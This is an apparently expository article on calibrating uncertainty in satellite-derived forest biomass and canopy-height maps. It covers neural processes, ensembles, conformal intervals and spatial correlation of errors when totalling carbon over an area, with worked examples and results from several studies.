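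A good prior can include information that calibration data from one region can't provide, such as how much regions differ. In the earlier example with regional offsets, suppose ecologists estimate that the offsets have a standard deviation of 15 tonnes per hectare between regions, and local noise has a standard deviation of 20. A model that includes both gives an interval of ±41 tonnes per hectare in a new region. If the ecologists' estimate is right, coverage is 90% on average over new regions, but if the offsets actually have a standard deviation of 30, coverage is only about 75%.

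Conformal calibration can correct a Bayesian neural network's prediction intervals without assuming that the prior is right. It divides each calibration error by the network's predicted standard deviation, then uses a quantile of these scaled errors as the multiplier on the standard deviation in new intervals. If the predicted standard deviation is a quarter of what it should be everywhere in the calibration region, the multiplier for a 90% interval rises from the Gaussian value of 1.645 to about 6.6.

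But if errors in a new region are six times the predicted standard deviation instead of four, the calibrated intervals have about 73% coverage. They would keep 90% coverage only if the network's predicted standard deviations grew in proportion to its errors.

### Networks that predict their own error

Many mapping networks use fixed weights and predict a distribution directly. A *Gaussian head* is an output layer that gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for each pixel. In training, the network minimises

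½[ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²].

The first term penalises a variance that is too large, and the second penalises one that is too small for the error. For places with the same predictors, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error. A *quantile head* instead predicts percentiles, using the uneven penalties described earlier, so its intervals can be asymmetric. Both methods mainly capture noise, and neither directly measures uncertainty about the weights.

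A *neural process*, which Young and Keshav used for their biomass maps, also uses measurements near the new place. In each training step, it receives 30–70% of the GEDI values in a tile about 11 kilometres across and predicts the rest. An attention mechanism gives more influence to observations that are nearby or have similar satellite features. A random variable, which the network estimates from all the observations in the tile, adds uncertainty about the landscape as a whole. The network outputs a mean and a variance. Unlike kriging with a fixed covariance function, it can widen its interval when nearby values vary widely.

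They trained and tested separate models in five regions, with a buffer of about 11 kilometres around the test tiles. The table shows the percentage of GEDI values that fell within one or two predicted standard deviations of the prediction. For a normal distribution, these would be 68% and 95%. The calculations use the logarithm of biomass.

| Region | Neural process, one SD | Neural process, two SDs | XGBoost, one SD | Dropout network, one SD |
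|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaviare, Colombia | 79% | 94% | 65% | 26% |
| Maine, United States | 75% | 95% | 59% | 25% |
| South Tyrol, Italy | 70% | 95% | 58% | 24% |
| Hokkaido, Japan | 86% | 97% | 56% | 27% |
| Tolima, Colombia | 71% | 93% | 57% | 28% |

The dropout network did so badly largely because its intervals reflected only the spread of 100 repeated predictions. Without a noise term, they left out the scatter in the actual errors that no network could predict from the satellite data.

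The neural process was much better calibrated, though its errors didn't quite follow a normal distribution. In Guaviare, 2% of GEDI values were more than three standard deviations from the prediction, about seven times the expected share. Kriging a random forest's errors gave almost identical coverage there. This method was slightly less accurate and several times slower, but its coverage suggests that good calibration within a region doesn't require a neural network.

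### From Maine to Tolima

Each model in the table was trained on tiles from the region where it was tested, so the figures don't show how well the models work in a new region. The January 2026 version of Young and Keshav's study also includes a test of transfer to a new region, from the temperate forests of Maine to the tropical mountains of Tolima. Only 29% of GEDI values fell within one standard deviation of the neural process's predictions, compared with 71% for the model trained in Tolima. For XGBoost, the figure was 15%.

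If the errors were normally distributed around zero, 29% would mean that their standard deviation was about 2.7 times the predicted one. A nominal 90% interval would then contain about 46% of the true values. A consistent bias could also produce the 29%, but it would need a different correction.

Further training on ten tiles from Tolima partly repaired the calibration. Tiles there contain about 800 GEDI footprints on average, so ten provide roughly 8,000 local values. A satellite can supply that many, but most regions have far fewer field plots. Training on more GEDI values also can't correct any local error in GEDI's own biomass estimates.

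Young and Keshav argue against conformal calibration partly because intervals calibrated in Maine would be wrong in Tolima. The objection is fair, but the transfer from Maine to Tolima shows that a neural process has the same problem.

Their follow-up, *Neural Processes Maintain Calibrated Biomass Estimates Across Spatiotemporal Gaps and Disturbance* (2026), tested gaps in time. They withheld all GEDI data from 2021 and predicted that year's biomass in separate test tiles, using data from 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023. The share of observed values within one standard deviation of the prediction was 77% in Guaviare, 80% in Ucayali, Peru, and 71% in Queensland, Australia. They also report good calibration where forest had recently been disturbed. These results are encouraging for filling a gap in a satellite record, but the models had training tiles from the same regions. A quantile random forest,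 which isn't Bayesian, gave similar shares of 75%, 75% and 69%.

### Canopy height and buildings

Two other studies from 2026 compared output heads without testing new regions. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, 2026) added a quantile head to an existing continental model of tree height. On 250 held-out image patches with about 49,000 GEDI heights, the nominal 90% intervals contained 88% of the heights and averaged 6.5 metres wide. In a separate comparison, the quantile head had 87% coverage with intervals 6.3 metres wide, while Gaussian heads had 93–94% coverage with intervals over 9 metres wide.

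Coverage was poor for tall trees. More than 30% of GEDI heights above 30 metres exceeded even the predicted 95th percentile. When pixels were grouped by predicted height instead, every group was well calibrated. The results differ because selecting trees that turned out to be tall also selects those that the model underestimated. A user who has only the map can't make that selection. But in a new region where trees are taller than they appear in satellite images, such underestimates could be typical.

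*Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks* (Yadav, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) compares Gaussian and quantile heads for predicting building height in four European countries, and canopy height and biomass in Finland. It uses the datasets' own training and test splits, which cover the same countries, and leaves tests under distribution shift to future work. With the Gaussian head, 68% of building heights, 82% of canopy heights and 75% of biomass values fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. The reported coverage of the quantile head's nominal 80% intervals was 82%, 79% and 82%, respectively.

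The quantile coverage figures are too high because Yadav and colleagues counted values as covered even when they missed the interval by up to 1 metre for canopy height or 10 tonnes for biomass. The typical error in canopy height was only about 2.5 metres. If errors were normally distributed with a spread equal to the typical error, and the intervals had a constant width, coverage without the tolerance would be about 61% for canopy height and 70% for biomass. The intervals from both heads also failed to cover many of the large errors in the tallest canopies and densest forest.

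Their comparison with an older global canopy map by Lang and colleagues comes closer to a test in a new region. That map's model learned from GEDI, whose orbit doesn't reach Finland, and its intervals come from an ensemble of networks with Gaussian heads. Its predictions in Finland were poor, with a typical error of 5.5 metres and an R² of 0.13, yet 79% of the true heights fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94% within two. In Schrödter and colleagues' test, the map's nominal 90% intervals contained only 64% of GEDI heights. The two studies used different reference measurements, so region alone may not explain the difference in coverage.

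## Disagreement within an ensemble as a measure of uncertainty

A map-maker can train several models for the same task and use the differences between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Yadav and colleagues describe ensembles as the most widely adopted uncertainty method in deep learning on satellite data. Ensembles are popular partly because they require no change to the model, only repeated training. Map-makers hope that models which agree near the training data will disagree in regions without measurements, so that the intervals widen there.

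### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is useful only if its members differ. Map-makers usually achieve this in one of these ways:

- **Random starts.** Training a neural network begins with random weights and uses the data in a random order. Repeating it with the same data therefore gives a different network each time. A set of such networks is a *deep ensemble*.
- **Resampled data.** Each model trains on a *bootstrap sample*, which the map-maker creates by drawing n plots at random from the n available, with replacement. A typical sample leaves out about 37% of the plots. A random forest does this for every tree and also considers only a random selection of predictors at each split.
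- **Different model types.** A forest, a neural network and a regression equation can all predict biomass from the same satellite data.

If M members make the predictions f₁ to f_M, with average f̄, their spread is

s = √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² / (M − 1)],

and the simplest 90% interval is f̄ ± 1.645s.

This interval leaves out noise. With unlimited data, every member might learn the exact average biomass for each combination of predictor values. The spread would then be zero, but individual hectares would still differ from the average. To include noise, each network can also predict a variance σᵢ². The total variance is then the average of the σᵢ² plus the variance of the fᵢ, the same sum as in a Bayesian predictive distribution.

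### What the spread measures

The *ambiguity decomposition* relates the spread to the error. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. For a place with true value y,

average of (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The average squared error of the members equals the squared error of the ensemble plus the spread. This follows from writing each member's error as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of fᵢ − f̄, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages.

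The last term, the spread, doesn't contain the true value y. It equals the amount by which averaging reduces the squared error, and it puts no limit on the error that remains.

Suppose five models predict 148, 149, 150, 151 and 152 tonnes per hectare for a forest that holds 260. Their squared errors average 12,102. The ensemble predicts 150, so its squared error is 110², or 12,100, and the spread of the five predictions accounts for the other 2. The formula for s gives a standard deviation of 1.6 tonnes, so the 90% interval runs from 147.4 to 152.6. The true value is 110 tonnes from the ensemble's prediction, about 42 times as far as either end of the interval. If the forest held 150 tonnes, the five predictions and the interval would be the same.

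Including noise widens the interval, but not by enough. If each model also predicted a noise standard deviation of 20 tonnes, the interval would be 117 to 183 tonnes.

### Errors that all members share

A second formula shows which errors the spread leaves out. Imagine that the map-maker repeats the whole process many times, with new training plots and new random starts. Leaving noise aside, the expected squared error of the ensemble at one place is

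b² + v/M + (1 − 1/M)c.

Here b is the average bias of the members, v is their average variance, and c is the average covariance between two members. Wood and colleagues credit this *bias–variance–covariance decomposition* to Ueda and Nakano (1996). If all members have the same bias, the expected value of s² is

v − c.

An ensemble's spread does not include its bias. Covariance between its members is worse in one respect, because it increases the ensemble's error while reducing the spread.

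Suppose each member is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, so v is 400, and the correlation between members is 0.9, so c is 360. The expected s² is 40, which gives a 90% interval of about ±10.4 tonnes. With five members, the ensemble's error has a standard deviation of 19.2 tonnes. If errors are normally distributed, the interval covers the true value about 41% of the time. A thousand members would reduce the standard deviation only to 19.0 tonnes and raise coverage to 42%.

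Networks in a deep ensemble usually train on the same plots, so any error that comes from the choice of plots affects them all. Sialelli and colleagues note that only the randomness of training makes such networks differ. If the training data are biased in a region, the networks learn similar biases and agree where they are wrong. Training each tree on a different bootstrap sample helps less than it might, because neighbouring plots are alike and a tree that misses one plot in a cluster probably trains on another beside it.

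### Why forests can agree when they extrapolate

In a standard regression forest, each tree sorts the training plots into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average measurement in each leaf. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest's prediction is therefore a weighted average of training values, so it can't fall outside their range. Its example is a forecast of corn yields in years that were hotter and drier than any in the training data.

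The five predictions of about 150 tonnes could come from trees in such a forest. Suppose canopy height is the only predictor, and no training plot has a canopy above 30 metres or more than 155 tonnes per hectare. A new hectare has a 45-metre canopy and 260 tonnes. Every tree puts it in the leaf with the tallest training plots and predicts about 150. A 60-metre canopy would fall in the same leaves, so neither the predictions nor their spread would change. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) likewise describes a forest's extrapolated predictions as close to the values of the nearest training samples. The trees may disagree if those samples vary widely, but their disagreement doesn't grow with distance from the data.

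Meyer and Pebesma illustrate the problem with a curve fitted to scattered points. Outside the range of the data, linear regression intervals widen, while the intervals from individual trees stay the same width. Quantile forests have the same weakness because they take their percentiles from the training values in the leaves.

They also compared the spread of predictions from 500 trees with the actual errors on their simulated map of Europe, and the spatial patterns did not match. The dissimilarity index, which does not use the trees' predictions, located the errors better than the trees' disagreement did. Its correlation with the absolute error was 0.71, but this does not test coverage, and the simulation favoured the index because the outcome followed one formula everywhere.

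### Neural networks beyond the training data

Neural networks can predict values outside the training range. The predictions of a ReLU network eventually follow a straight line, and its slope can differ between members of the ensemble. Suppose five networks agree at 30 metres, the edge of the data, and then predict increases of 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9 tonnes for every additional metre of canopy. The standard deviation of their predictions is about 4 tonnes at 35 metres and 16 tonnes at 50 metres, so the interval widens with distance from the data, as it should.

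The interval may still be far too narrow. If biomass actually rises by 14 tonnes per metre, the average prediction at 50 metres is 120 tonnes too low, but the 90% interval based on the spread is only ±26 tonnes. The networks differ in slope because of random variation in training, and there is no reason for the size of that variation to match the error in their average slope.

Networks do make large errors in one direction when applied to new forests. *Sub-Meter Canopy Height Synthesis from Sentinel-2 via Anchored Residual Flow* (2026) describes a system trained in the contiguous United States and tested, without further training, in Norway, British Columbia and New Zealand. On four tiles of New Zealand rainforest with average canopy heights of 11 to 25 metres, its mean absolute error was 7.8 to 14.5 metres. It correctly showed clearings and roads as low but consistently underestimated the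 tallest forest. The test didn't involve an ensemble, but several networks trained on the same American forests would probably share much of this error, because their training data would have the same gap.

### The case for deep ensembles, and a challenge to it

Deep ensembles became a standard choice for data unlike the training set because they did well in comparisons with other methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep ensembles gave well-calibrated uncertainty estimates for classification and regression. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on shifted data and found that ensembles were less overconfident than the alternatives. However, a method can be less overconfident than others and still have too little coverage.

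The usual explanation was that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this with image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* For a classifier, an ensemble's uncertainty can be split into the average uncertainty of the individual networks and the spread between them. They trained ten ensembles on one set of small photographs and three on a larger image collection, then tested them on familiar and shifted images.

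The spread was larger on shifted images. But it was almost the same on familiar and shifted images when the individual networks were equally uncertain about them. The differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added very little information about the shift beyond the individual networks' own uncertainty.

They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of similar accuracy. Both improved on a single small network, mostly on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. More generally, an ensemble performed about as well on shifted images as a single network that matched it on familiar images. Combining different network designs didn't change this.

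Abe and colleagues found that ensembles reliably improve on their own members, and that matching an ensemble with a single larger network isn't always easy. They also showed that exact Bayesian inference does give a larger spread on unfamiliar data, even after allowing for noise, so the problem is with deep ensembles as an approximation to it.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to maps. Abe and colleagues studied only classification, and they caution that the results may not extend to random forests. Also, a biomass network without a noise output gives no uncertainty estimate by itself, so the ensemble's spread is the map-maker's only measure of uncertainty.

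### Coverage on biomass maps

Young and Keshav tested how well the spread measures uncertainty in biomass estimates for Guaviare, Colombia, using GEDI values as the truth. They compared a random forest, which used the spread between its trees, with two ensembles of five neural networks. One ensemble used only the spread between the networks, while the other also included a predicted noise variance. The table also includes their quantile forest for comparison.

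| Method | Within one standard deviation | Within two |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, for a normal distribution | 68.3% | 95.4% |
| Random forest, spread of trees | 19.1% | 39.8% |
| Five networks, spread only | 41.8% | 69.8% |
| Five networks, spread and noise | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| Quantile forest | 77.2% | 91.4% |

Intervals based on spread alone covered far too few values, even in the region where the models were trained. The forest did only slightly better in the other four regions, where 19% to 26% of values fell within one standard deviation. The intervals were too narrow mostly because they left out noise. When the networks also predicted the noise, slightly more values than expected fell within one standard deviation, but 3.5% were still more than three standard deviations away, about 13 times the expected share.

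The coverage of a forest's spread also depends heavily on how deep its trees are. Young and Keshav varied the depth in Guaviare. These are the results for forests of 1,000 trees, with R² calculated for the logarithm of biomass.

| Maximum number of splits in a row | R² | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 30% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 75% |
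| 20 | 0.71 | 74% |

Deepening the trees from 6 splits to 10 hardly changed accuracy but nearly doubled coverage, probably because a shallow tree averages many GEDI values in each leaf, so their noise cancels. A leaf in a deep tree may contain only a few values, and their noise then appears as disagreement between trees. The deep forests came close to nominal coverage because their spread included this noise, so their coverage isn't evidence that the spread would grow in an unfamiliar region. Forests of similar accuracy can have very different coverage, so the 19% in the first table isn't typical of every forest. A map-maker who chooses the depth for accuracy or speed also changes the interval width, perhaps without realising it.

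XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, so the differences between trees don't measure uncertainty. Young and Keshav instead trained it to predict percentiles. In their later test on a year that wasn't in the training data, 64% to 71% of values in the three regions were within one standard deviation. In Guaviare, however, the errors divided by their predicted standard deviations had a standard deviation of 5.7 instead of 1, so some intervals were much too narrow.

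### Correlation, coverage and held-out regions

The Guaviare figures don't show whether the spread grows in a new region, because the training and test tiles came from the same region. Sialelli and colleagues recommend holding out a whole region or biome, then checking whether the uncertainty rises there and whether it matches the errors. They consider this the only direct test when the target region has no reference data.

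Both checks are necessary because the spread can rise with the error and still be much too small. If the spreads at three places are 2, 4 and 6 tonnes and the errors are 20, 40 and 60, the correlation is perfect, but none of the 90% intervals contains the true value. Mapmakers could use such a spread to rank places for new fieldwork or to mask the least reliable pixels, but they couldn't use it to support a carbon claim without correcting it first.

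The best coverage figures for an ensemble in a new region come from the global canopy map by Lang and colleagues, which uses ten networks that each predict a mean and a variance. In Finland, 79% of heights were within one predicted standard deviation, although none of the training data came from there. That is encouraging, but it tests the predicted noise and the disagreement between networks together. If the networks predicted a lot of noise in Finland, coverage could be high even if they hardly disagreed. The result also doesn't hold everywhere, since the map's nominal 90% intervals had only 64% coverage in another test.

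### Making the members differ

Making ensemble members less alike should reduce the errors they share. *Self-Supervised Tree-level Biomass Estimation in Urban Environments* (2026) describes an ensemble of 25 models that differ in their geographic training data and configuration. The models classify pixels, and the researchers use maps of the models' uncertainty when choosing an equation to estimate the biomass of each tree crown. They suggest that disagreement among the models can indicate places with little training data.

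Training each model on a different region could also reveal differences between regions. In the earlier example, the regions' offsets have a standard deviation of 15 tonnes. Five models, each trained in a different region, would give predictions for a new place that differ by about that much, whereas five models trained on all the regions together would average out the offsets and might agree almost perfectly. The spread of the separate models reflects the uncertainty in a new region only if the training regions differ from each other about as much as the new region differs from them. Even then, five regions give only a rough estimate of the variation, with a standard error of about 35% if the offsets are normally distributed. Each model also has less data, so its own predictions are likely to be worse.

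Using different predictors helps when they fail for different reasons. An optical model may stop responding to biomass in dense forest while a model based on laser heights continues to respond, so their disagreement would be a useful warning. But neither would detect denser wood in trees of the same height and colour, so both could be wrong by the same amount.

An ensemble of different equations can reveal uncertainty about the shape of a relationship. Suppose one equation makes biomass proportional to canopy height and another makes it proportional to height to the power 1.5, and both give 150 tonnes at 20 metres. Between 18 and 22 metres they differ by at most about 8 tonnes, which is hard to detect when plots scatter by 20 tonnes. At 40 metres they predict 300 and 424 tonnes.

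*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) tests this idea on 109 problems outside mapping, using equations found by a search guided by a language model. Ordinary conformal intervals and intervals based on disagreement between equations both had about 90% coverage on familiar data. When the equations had to extrapolate, using disagreement raised coverage on 58 problems in one version of the search and 60 in another. Both kinds of interval used the same predictions and calibration data, so better predictions can't explain the gain, but the paper acknowledges that wider intervals might. The method also requires at least some of the equations to extrapolate roughly correctly.

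Disagreement is not valuable in itself. If two of the five models in the first example predicted 100 and 200 tonnes instead of 148 and 152, the 90% interval would widen to 92 to 208, but the average prediction would still be 150 and the interval would still miss 260. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that it is generally difficult to increase the spread without also affecting the bias. Wood and colleagues therefore argue for balancing diversity against the members' bias and variance rather than maximising it.

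### Using the spread in a conformal score

The map-maker can also use the spread as the estimate of likely error size in the scaled conformal score described earlier, which divides each calibration error by that estimate. As with a Bayesian network's standard deviation, scaling corrects a spread that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but does not correct one that fails to grow with the error in a new region. A forest's spread may not grow at all outside the training range. In the example with five predictions around 150 tonnes, the multiplier q would have to be about 70 for the interval to include 260 tonnes.

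If the ensemble members make almost identical predictions at a calibration plot but the error there is ordinary, the plot's score is very large. Enough such plots raise q and make the intervals too wide everywhere else. Adding a constant to the spread, or including predicted noise, prevents this. The map-maker should choose the constant without using the calibration plots, because otherwise the guarantee may not hold.

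The calibration can also account for differences between regions. The map-maker trains the ensemble in some regions, then calculates the score of one random plot from each of several others. If the calibration regions and the new region are random draws from the same larger set of regions, their scores are exchangeable, and the coverage guarantee applies to a random place in the new region, even if the relation between predictors and biomass varies from region to region. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine calibration regions in addition to those used for training, and training more models doesn't reduce that number.

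## From intervals at single places to the total for an area

A forest owner sells carbon from a whole property, so the buyer needs a range for the property's total. Even correct intervals for every pixel aren't enough to calculate that range, because it also depends on how often errors at different places go in the same direction.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a map has N pixels, and the errors e₁ to e_N each have a standard deviation of σ. The variance of their average is

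(1/N²) [Σ var(eᵢ) + Σ cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different pixels, counting each pair in both orders. The first sum has N terms, each equal to σ². The second has N(N − 1) terms with an average of ρ̄σ², where ρ̄ is the average correlation between the errors at two different pixels. The variance of the average is therefore

σ² [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ̄].

The table shows how the standard error of the average depends on ρ̄ for a 10,000-hectare forest with one pixel per hectare and an error standard deviation of 60 tonnes per hectare. The confidence intervals assume normally distributed errors.

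| Average correlation | Standard error (tonnes per hectare) | 90% confidence interval | Equivalent number of independent pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | ±1.0 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | ±3.3 | 909 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | ±14.0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | ±31.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 60 | ±98.7 | 1 |

An average correlation of only 0.02 between errors makes the standard error 14 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. Smaller pixels would hardly reduce it, because it is already close to its lower limit of σ√ρ̄, which is about 8.5.

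A correlation of 0.02 is easy to overlook. It would arise if all pixels in the forest shared one offset with a standard deviation of 8.5 tonnes and each also had a much larger error of its own. The 90% intervals for single pixels are ±99 tonnes in every row of the table, so we can't tell which row applies by testing their coverage.

The formula also assumes that errors average to zero. If the map has an offset, conformal calibration can restore the coverage of the pixel intervals, but the offset remains in the estimated average for the forest.

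### Why adding up the lower bounds fails

A cautious seller who adds up the lower ends of all the pixel intervals will get a minimum that is much too low. If the map predicts an average of 150 tonnes per hectare, this method gives about 51 tonnes per hectare, or 513,000 tonnes for the forest. With an average correlation of 0.02, the lower end of the correct 90% interval is 136 tonnes per hectare, or 1.36 million tonnes. For normally distributed errors, adding the lower ends is the same as assuming a correlation of 1, which means that if the map badly overestimates one pixel, it badly overestimates them all.

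The sum isn't always cautious, either. Suppose each hectare has an independent 4% chance of having been cleared recently, and holds exactly 150 tonnes unless it has been. A lower bound of 150 tonnes is then correct 96% of the time for a single hectare. For 100 hectares the bounds add up to 15,000 tonnes, but the forest holds that much only if none of it has been cleared, which has a probability of 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2%.

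### Estimating the correlation from measured errors

Wadoux and Heuvelink (2023), in *Uncertainty of spatial averages and totals of natural resource maps*, criticise published estimates of global forest carbon fluxes and dryland soils for treating map errors as uncorrelated. Block kriging, a version of kriging that predicts averages over areas, accounts for the correlation but is slow on large maps and requires geostatistical expertise. They propose a simpler method for any model that estimates uncertainty at single places:

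1. Estimate the uncertainty at every place on the map, for example with a quantile forest or conformal prediction.
2. Convert it to a standard deviation σ(s) for the error at each place s.
3. Predict each measured place with a model that didn't train on that measurement, and divide the error by σ(s).
4. Fit a function ρ(h) to these standardised errors, which gives the correlation between two places h kilometres apart.
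5. Draw two random places s and u from the area and calculate σ(s)σ(u)ρ(h), where h is the distance between them.
6. Repeat this many times and average the results, which gives the variance of the area's average error. Wadoux and Heuvelink used 10,000 pairs.
7. For a total instead of an average, multiply the variance by the square of the area.
8. Take the square root to get the standard error, then add and subtract 1.645 times this value for a 90% confidence interval.

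The method allows the size of the errors to vary across the map, but assumes that the correlation between errors at two places depends only on the distance between them. It also needs enough measurements to estimate that correlation. Where there are few or none, Wadoux and Heuvelink suggest using expert judgement, though they consider it no substitute for data.

### French soils and Congo basin forests

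Their first case study used block kriging to map soil carbon in France from 2,084 samples on a regular 16-kilometre grid. The standard error averaged 74% of the predicted value at a single place, 11% for a department, 5% for a region and 1% for the whole country. About 70% of the variance that the predictors left unexplained was local scatter with no correlation between sites. The rest was correlated only up to about 96 kilometres, so most errors cancelled out across the country.

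The other case study applied the new method to forest biomass in the Congo basin. It used 59,867 one-kilometre pixels for which Ploton and colleagues had estimated biomass from field plots. Wadoux and Heuvelink compared a random forest with a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each predictor and adds the results. The table gives totals in millions of tonnes.

| Model | Root-mean-square error (tonnes per hectare) | Total biomass | Standard error | 90% confidence interval |
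|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64 | 41,866 | 1,713 | 39,000–44,700 |
| Generalized additive model | 74 | 46,791 | 2,365 | 42,900–50,700 |

The totals differ by 12%, and each lies outside the other's 90% interval. Wadoux and Heuvelink attribute the difference mainly to the models' different assumptions. Each interval is based on its own model's predictions, so neither includes the uncertainty from choosing between models.

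The standard errors are also sensitive to how the correlation between errors is modelled. For the random forest, the fitted correlation has a short-range part, which fades within 3.4 kilometres, and a long-range part, which extends over 2,245 kilometres. Short-range errors cancel almost completely over an area as large as the Congo basin, so nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from the long-range part. That part makes up only about 3% of the variance of the standardised errors, and Wadoux and Heuvelink set its size by hand. If it were 6%, the standard error would be about 40% larger.

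They estimated the correlation from random ten-fold cross-validation. In Ploton and colleagues' study, this method failed to reveal any spatial pattern in the errors, so the intervals for the Congo basin may be too narrow where large areas of forest have no plots.

### Correlation over one kilometre and over 100

In *A comprehensive framework for assessing the accuracy and uncertainty*, Araza, de Bruin and colleagues compared four global biomass maps with as many as 116,181 field plots that the map-makers hadn't used for calibration. Errors were correlated over distances of 50 to 104 kilometres, depending on the map. They suggest that this correlation comes partly from predictors such as climate and terrain, which vary smoothly over long distances and may pass that pattern on to the errors.

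They used the covariances to calculate a confidence interval for the total biomass of the tropics. They also corrected each map with a model of its bias, because all four maps overestimated biomass in sparse forest and underestimated it in dense forest. For 2000, the correction raised the total from 354 to 406 billion tonnes. This increase of 52 billion is about nine times the 5.8 billion given for the uncorrected map's 95% confidence interval. The interval was therefore too narrow to cover the bias, even though it accounted for correlation.

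The interval for the corrected total was only 0.9 billion tonnes wide, which is hard to believe. The bias models explained just 24% to 36% of the variation in bias, and the interval appears to leave out the uncertainty of the correction itself. The correction also moved the total further from the 303 billion tonnes that countries together reported to the United Nations for the same year.

For a single property, correlation over short distances matters more. Johnson, Domke and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to parcels*, estimated standard errors for 2,224 land parcels in New York State, all smaller than about 2,000 hectares. Errors were correlated at distances of up to about one kilometre. Ignoring this correlation would have reduced the estimated variance by 38% to 81%, depending on parcel size, and the standard error by about 21% to 56%.

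In parcels larger than about 1,000 hectares, the choice of training plots was the biggest source of uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues measured this uncertainty by refitting the model to 1,000 resampled sets of plots. It shrinks little as the area grows, because a different set of plots can shift predictions across the whole map. More inventory plots would reduce it, whereas estimates for small parcels would improve more with a better model.

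A map can't show the correlation for every pair of pixels, so the researchers also fitted a formula that estimates a parcel's standard error from its area, perimeter, biomass and forest cover. According to the formula, doubling a parcel's area without changing its shape reduces the standard error by about 15%, compared with 29% if errors were independent.

### Correcting a map with random plots

The map-maker can avoid modelling the correlation by measuring a random sample of plots in the area. The *difference estimator* adds the average error at those plots to the map's average:

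estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where the first sum covers all N pixels and the second covers the n plots. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the formula to survey statisticians in 1976. Machine-learning researchers introduced the same formula in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. Statisticians also call the approach *model-assisted*, because the model improves the estimate but doesn't have to be right.

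Suppose the map's average for the 10,000-hectare forest is 165 tonnes per hectare, and crews measure 100 random plots, each covering one pixel. The measured values are on average 12 tonnes below the predictions, so the corrected estimate is 153. If the errors at the plots have a standard deviation of 60 tonnes, the standard error is 60/√100, or 6 tonnes. The 90% confidence interval is then about 143 to 163, which excludes the uncorrected average of 165.

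The plots could also provide an estimate without the map. If biomass varies between hectares with a standard deviation of 90 tonnes, the average of the 100 measurements has a standard error of 9 tonnes. Crews would need 225 plots to match the precision of the corrected map.

The estimate is unbiased even if the model is bad. The true average is the map's average plus the average error over all N pixels. When every pixel has the same chance of selection, the expected average error at the plots equals the average error over all pixels, whatever caused the errors. A poor model makes the errors more variable, which widens the interval. As in conformal calibration, the plots must be separate from the training data. If they aren't, the map-maker can use errors from cross-validation instead.

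Choosing plots at random also keeps the interval valid despite spatial correlation, as it does in conformal prediction. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) notes that the correction is unbiased under repeated sampling whatever the spatial dependence, as long as it weights the plots according to the sampling design.

If the map's errors vary more than biomass itself, using the map makes the estimate less precise. A version called PPI++, which Mozer equates with the survey statisticians' generalized regression estimator, therefore adjusts how much the map counts:

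estimate = average of the plots + λ × (map average over all pixels − map average at the plots).

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 leaves the map out of the estimate. The estimate is most precise when λ equals the covariance between measured and predicted biomass divided by the variance of the predictions.

### Biomass in Oregon's counties

In *An approach to estimating forest biomass while quantifying estimate uncertainty*, Emick, Babcock and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of correction on a machine-learning map of forest biomass in Oregon. They used the national forest inventory, which measures about 940 forested plots in the state each year. At those plots, the map overestimated biomass by almost 60 tonnes per hectare on average. They fitted a regression between plot biomass and map values across Oregon, then corrected each county's estimate using the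 average remaining error at that county's plots.

For the whole state, the corrected estimates were close to those from plots alone and had narrower intervals. Results for counties depended on the number of plots. Klamath County had about 84 plots a year, and its corrected estimates were precise. In Clackamas County, with about 23 plots a year, estimates from plots alone rose from 275 tonnes per hectare in 2003 to nearly 375 in 2004, then fell to 240 in 2005. These swings probably reflect which plots the crews measured each year rather than changes in the forest. Using the map made the estimates steadier, but precision still fell sharply in counties with fewer than about 30 plots. Benton County had about five plots a year but none in 2005, 2007 and 2015, so the correction was impossible in those years.

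Emick and colleagues also tested a spatial regression that uses errors at plots outside the county, much as kriging does. It gave the narrowest intervals where plots were few and could produce an estimate where there were none, but its validity depends on the model of spatial dependence. The regression's nominal 95% intervals contained 93% of the measurements at held-out plots, but the researchers chose those plots at random, so most of them probably had other plots nearby. They couldn't test the intervals for counties, because nobody has measured the true biomass of an area larger than a plot.

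Using data from elsewhere doesn't always improve precision. *Multivariate spatial models for small area estimation of species-specific forest inventory parameters* (2025) estimates the biomass of 20 tree species in 1,306 counties of the southern United States. Its spatial model gave more precise estimates than plots alone across most of the region, but less precise ones in the west and in southern Florida.

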